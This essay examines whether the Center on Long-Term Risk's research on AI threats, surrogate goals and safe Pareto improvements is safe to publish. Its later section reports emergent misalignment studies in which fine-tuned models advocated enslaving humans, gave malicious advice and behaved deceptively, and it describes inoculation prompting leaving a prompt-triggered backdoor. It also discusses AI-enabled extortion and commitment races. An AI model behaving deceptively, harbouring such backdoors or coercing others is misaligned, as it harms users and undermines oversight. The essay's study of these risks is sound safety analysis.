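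He also asked questions whose answers could be sensitive. He suggested case studies of nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, which might look at what threateners gain and what makes a target vulnerable. The findings could presumably help an extortionist too. But an agenda consists mostly of questions, which would help an extortionist much less than the answers, so CLR's openness about its agenda is only weak evidence that the results would be safe to publish.

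Daniel Kokotajlo had already written publicly about a related danger, commitment races, in a 2019 Alignment Forum post published while he had a grant from CLR's fund. Clifton illustrated the problem with Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. In his version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, both get 0 if both swerve, and both lose 10 if they crash. If neither driver can commit or predict the other, the equilibrium is for each to drive straight 10% of the time, so they crash 1% of the time. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first will win. If both throw out their wheels before either has seen the other do it, they are certain to crash.

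Transparency can make commitment races more or less dangerous. A country that monitors its rival may notice a doomsday device before it is finished, but a driver in a game of chicken has little reason to throw out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it. Readers of a public warning about commitment races learn that committing first is an advantage, but also why it is dangerous for everyone to try. Since nobody wants the conflict that could result, even a selfish reader has some reason to look for a way to avoid it.

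### What the 2020 agenda left out

In its plans for 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed topics that it considered very important but had left out of the agenda because they "did not fit its scope". One was nontechnical work on strategic threats. Most of the others, such as population ethics, space governance and rights for digital minds, have no obvious connection to threats, so the omission is weak evidence of secrecy.

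A topic left out of the agenda could still be discussed publicly. Malevolence was on the same list, and David Althaus and Tobias Baumann published a long post about malevolent leaders in 2020. The boundary was not very sharp either, since a case study of hostage-taking need not be technical. The list is consistent with CLR having written nontechnical papers on threats and kept them internal, or with it having written very little on the subject.

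### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

Surrogate goals, the best-known defence in the agenda, began as unpublished work. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in 2016 while working at the Center, and Baumann published the first blog post about them in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann called the new, harmless goal a "honeypot" for threats.

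Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone threatens an AI system with something terrible, the system refuses to comply, and the threatener follows through. If this would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss is 10. Now suppose that, before anyone makes a threat, the system's designers give it the extra goal of stopping people from painting a certain rock blue. The system takes a threat to paint the rock exactly as seriously as a threat to cause suffering, so the threatener threatens to paint the rock instead. The chance that the threatener follows through is still 10%, but the result is a blue rock, so the expected loss is zero.

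The surrogate goal doesn't prevent concessions. If there is also a 20% chance that the system gives in and hands over resources worth 30, it loses 6 in expectation with or without the rock. The surrogate goal therefore reduces its total expected loss from 16 to 6.

This works only if the threatener prefers threatening the rock. Clifton arranged this by making the threatener lose very slightly less from carrying out the surrogate threat, as these payoffs show.

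| | Threat against the original goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | Target −5, threatener +5 | Target −5, threatener +5 |
| Target refuses and the threatener follows through | Target −10, threatener −2 | Target 0, threatener −1.9 |

If the target refuses both kinds of threat 20% of the time, the threatener expects 3.60 from the original threat and 3.62 from the surrogate one, so it picks the surrogate. But if the target is a little less worried about the rock and refuses surrogate threats 21% of the time, the threatener expects only about 3.55 from threatening the rock and goes back to threatening what the target really values. A bigger discount would leave more room for error, but it would also make threats more profitable, which might attract more of them.

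The threatener must also believe that the system cares about the rock, which is difficult because outsiders are unlikely to be able to identify an AI system's goals easily. Clifton suggested that a system might use a cryptographic proof to reveal its surrogate goal without revealing how it would respond to a threat. Even an honest system could misjudge what the threatener wants. Baumann pointed out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive the two threats are relative to each other. For example, the threatener may live far from the rock.

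Another possible failure is that the system starts to protect the rock as well. After adopting one surrogate goal, it may adopt a second to protect the first, and then a third. Each has to be a more tempting target than the one before, so the system could end up giving away far more than it would have with a single surrogate goal.

The target has to reveal its surrogate goal, because a threatener who does not know about it will threaten something that matters. It also helps if the threatener already understands why anyone would adopt such a strange goal, and publishing the general theory makes that easier. Publication gives the threatener little advantage over the target, since the defence leaves the threatener about as well off as before and the target better off. So at least one defence against threats seems safe to publish, and it probably works better if it is widely known.

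Baumann and Clifton published the general ways in which the method can fail. Designers need to know these, and publishing them is much less dangerous than publishing the details of a particular system. If a company had given its AI a surrogate goal, for example, a report showing that the AI refused surrogate threats slightly more often than real ones would give threateners a reason to make real threats instead.

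### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal makes a failure to agree less destructive without changing the bargaining itself. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) extend this idea to other kinds of negotiation. Under the formal definition in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, an SPI must leave each party at least as well off as before, for every combination of original strategies in a given set. The parties therefore don't need to agree on what would be fair or know in advance how they would have bargained.

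A simulated war is an example. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 20. The stronger country can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from a war and the weaker one 40 − 20 = 20. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can give the territory to the winner of a simulated war and expect 60 and 40 instead. Both avoid the losses from fighting, and the stronger country keeps its advantage.

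The parties might still refuse to take part, because people can bargain harder when failure does less harm. Suppose a country would normally demand half of a resource, but demands 60% once it knows that a failed negotiation will lead only to a simulation. Its rival may then prefer not to use the simulator. One remedy DiGiovanni discusses is for each party to make the demands it would have made if the other had not taken part. It is an open question whether this is enough, since a party might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to take part.

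CLR's main published result on this problem came from work that Clifton had described as mostly non-public in his report on 2023. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player always prefers a program that can renegotiate when the original demands would lead to conflict. Under similar assumptions, players who do the best they can given their beliefs are each guaranteed at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In a dispute over a resource, this might mean getting none of it but avoiding a war. They also proved that renegotiation cannot guarantee anything better.

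This theorem seems unlikely to help anyone make a threat, since it concerns how to limit the damage when bargaining fails. The commitments it relies on, however, can more easily be used for harm as well as good. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and find out too late that the other has done the same. He favours "differential progress on cooperative commitments", which means advancing the helpful uses of commitment faster than the harmful ones. This is a sensible way to choose research topics, but it helps less in deciding whether to publish a result that has both kinds of use.

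### What the SPI agenda keeps private

The Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. He thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) anyway, but worries that early systems or their developers might accidentally rule them out. For example, a company might forbid its AI from ever changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for this case might solve the problem with little downside.

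Researchers will test whether language models endorse commitments that rule out SPIs or make clear mistakes when reasoning about SPIs. They will also study when agents have reason to accept an SPI, and use the results to persuade AI companies to keep the option open. Finally, they will prepare to hand over some of the research to AI systems, partly by building a benchmark of how well models can do it.

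DiGiovanni plans to restrict the benchmark because CLR takes "dual-use concerns about advancing general conceptual reasoning seriously". For now, the default is to use it internally and not to give it to AI companies as a training target. CLR's annual reviews never give a hazard-based reason like this for restricting a specific piece of work. The worry, however, is that the benchmark could help companies build more capable AI. It isn't directly about helping threateners, and it would apply equally to a benchmark on a harmless branch of philosophy.

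Other parts of the research are private for less clear reasons. DiGiovanni mentions an unpublished finding that the main argument for the 2025 theorem seems to work even if the players do not commit simultaneously, but he adds that CLR still needs to check it, so it sounds unfinished. He also plans to ask models to reproduce known but "non-public" results in SPI theory. Keeping those results off the internet for a while would make the test more informative, though he doesn't give this as a reason. CLR doesn't explain why the code repository behind *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning* is private, but researchers often keep unfinished code private, so outsiders can infer very little about hazards from this.

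CLR also has a practical reason to be open about SPIs, since hardly anyone works on them and recruiting more people would be difficult without explaining the subject in public. *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, an advert for a four-week online course in August 2026, puts the field at about 2.5 full-time equivalents.

### Publishing research on malicious models

CLR's second current agenda, the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, is about language models that develop malicious traits. Two years earlier, Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed measuring the properties that make AI systems more likely to contribute to catastrophic conflict. The newer agenda covers how such properties arise and how to steer them, and it includes sadism and spite outside conflict. A persona is a collection of traits that tend to go together. If training reinforces one trait, a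 model may start to show others from the same persona without being trained on them.

The most prominent publication on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list is an example of studying threats openly. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke (who wrote CLR's persona agenda) and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, then asked them questions unrelated to coding. Some of the models responded that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

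In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, the researchers changed the training data as a control, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The models seem to have learnt something from the context in which they wrote the code, perhaps that they were the kind of assistant that secretly harms its users.

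Also in 2025, an overlapping group of researchers published a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then remove the instruction when they use the model. In a toy version, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model always to speak Spanish, it learnt to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. CLR researchers later reported that the method leaves a backdoor, because prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring out the trait. They also published a way to narrow the backdoor.

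Publication seems to have gone well here, but this is an easier case than threats. AI companies needed the warning because they could cause emergent misalignment by accident. Someone who wanted a malicious model would gain little from the paper, since they could already train one on malicious text. Some of the people who found the problem also worked on the countermeasure, so they might have made the same progress by sharing the finding privately. CLR's openness about personas is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a new and effective way of making threats.

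### How much the open literature gives away

Researchers outside CLR also discuss coercion by AI systems in public. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems. Clifton is one of its many authors, with CLR among his affiliations, though the report states that its authors' organisations do not necessarily endorse it. The report warns that AI surveillance tools could extract private information for use in blackmail, and that an attacker could hack an AI system to limit its resources. If AI makes hacking easier without improving defences as much, extortion could become cheaper, more common and harder to detect.

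They also note that a commitment can help either side, since someone who credibly refuses to negotiate with extortionists is a less attractive victim. Their research directions include limiting commitment power and keeping humans involved. When they discuss coercion, they name kinds of threat that a newspaper reader could think of, but they don't work out which demands would succeed or how to choose a victim. This suggests that people can warn the public about AI extortion without helping extortionists much.

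The report and the 2020 agenda show that CLR's researchers have been willing to discuss threats publicly, but mostly general mechanisms, which were often public already, and defences that both sides have some reason to want. This openness is not a good guide to how CLR would treat a detailed finding that mainly helped the threatener.

Reading more of CLR's published work would not solve this problem, because a research group that has never written anything dangerous could have the same publication list as one that withholds all its dangerous papers. The occasional mention of a non-public result shows that some work has been withheld, but not what it contains.

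Nobody is known to have used CLR's publications to make a threat, but this is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe. AI systems that could cause suffering on an astronomical scale do not exist yet, and anyone who used a research paper to plan a threat would be unlikely to disclose it.
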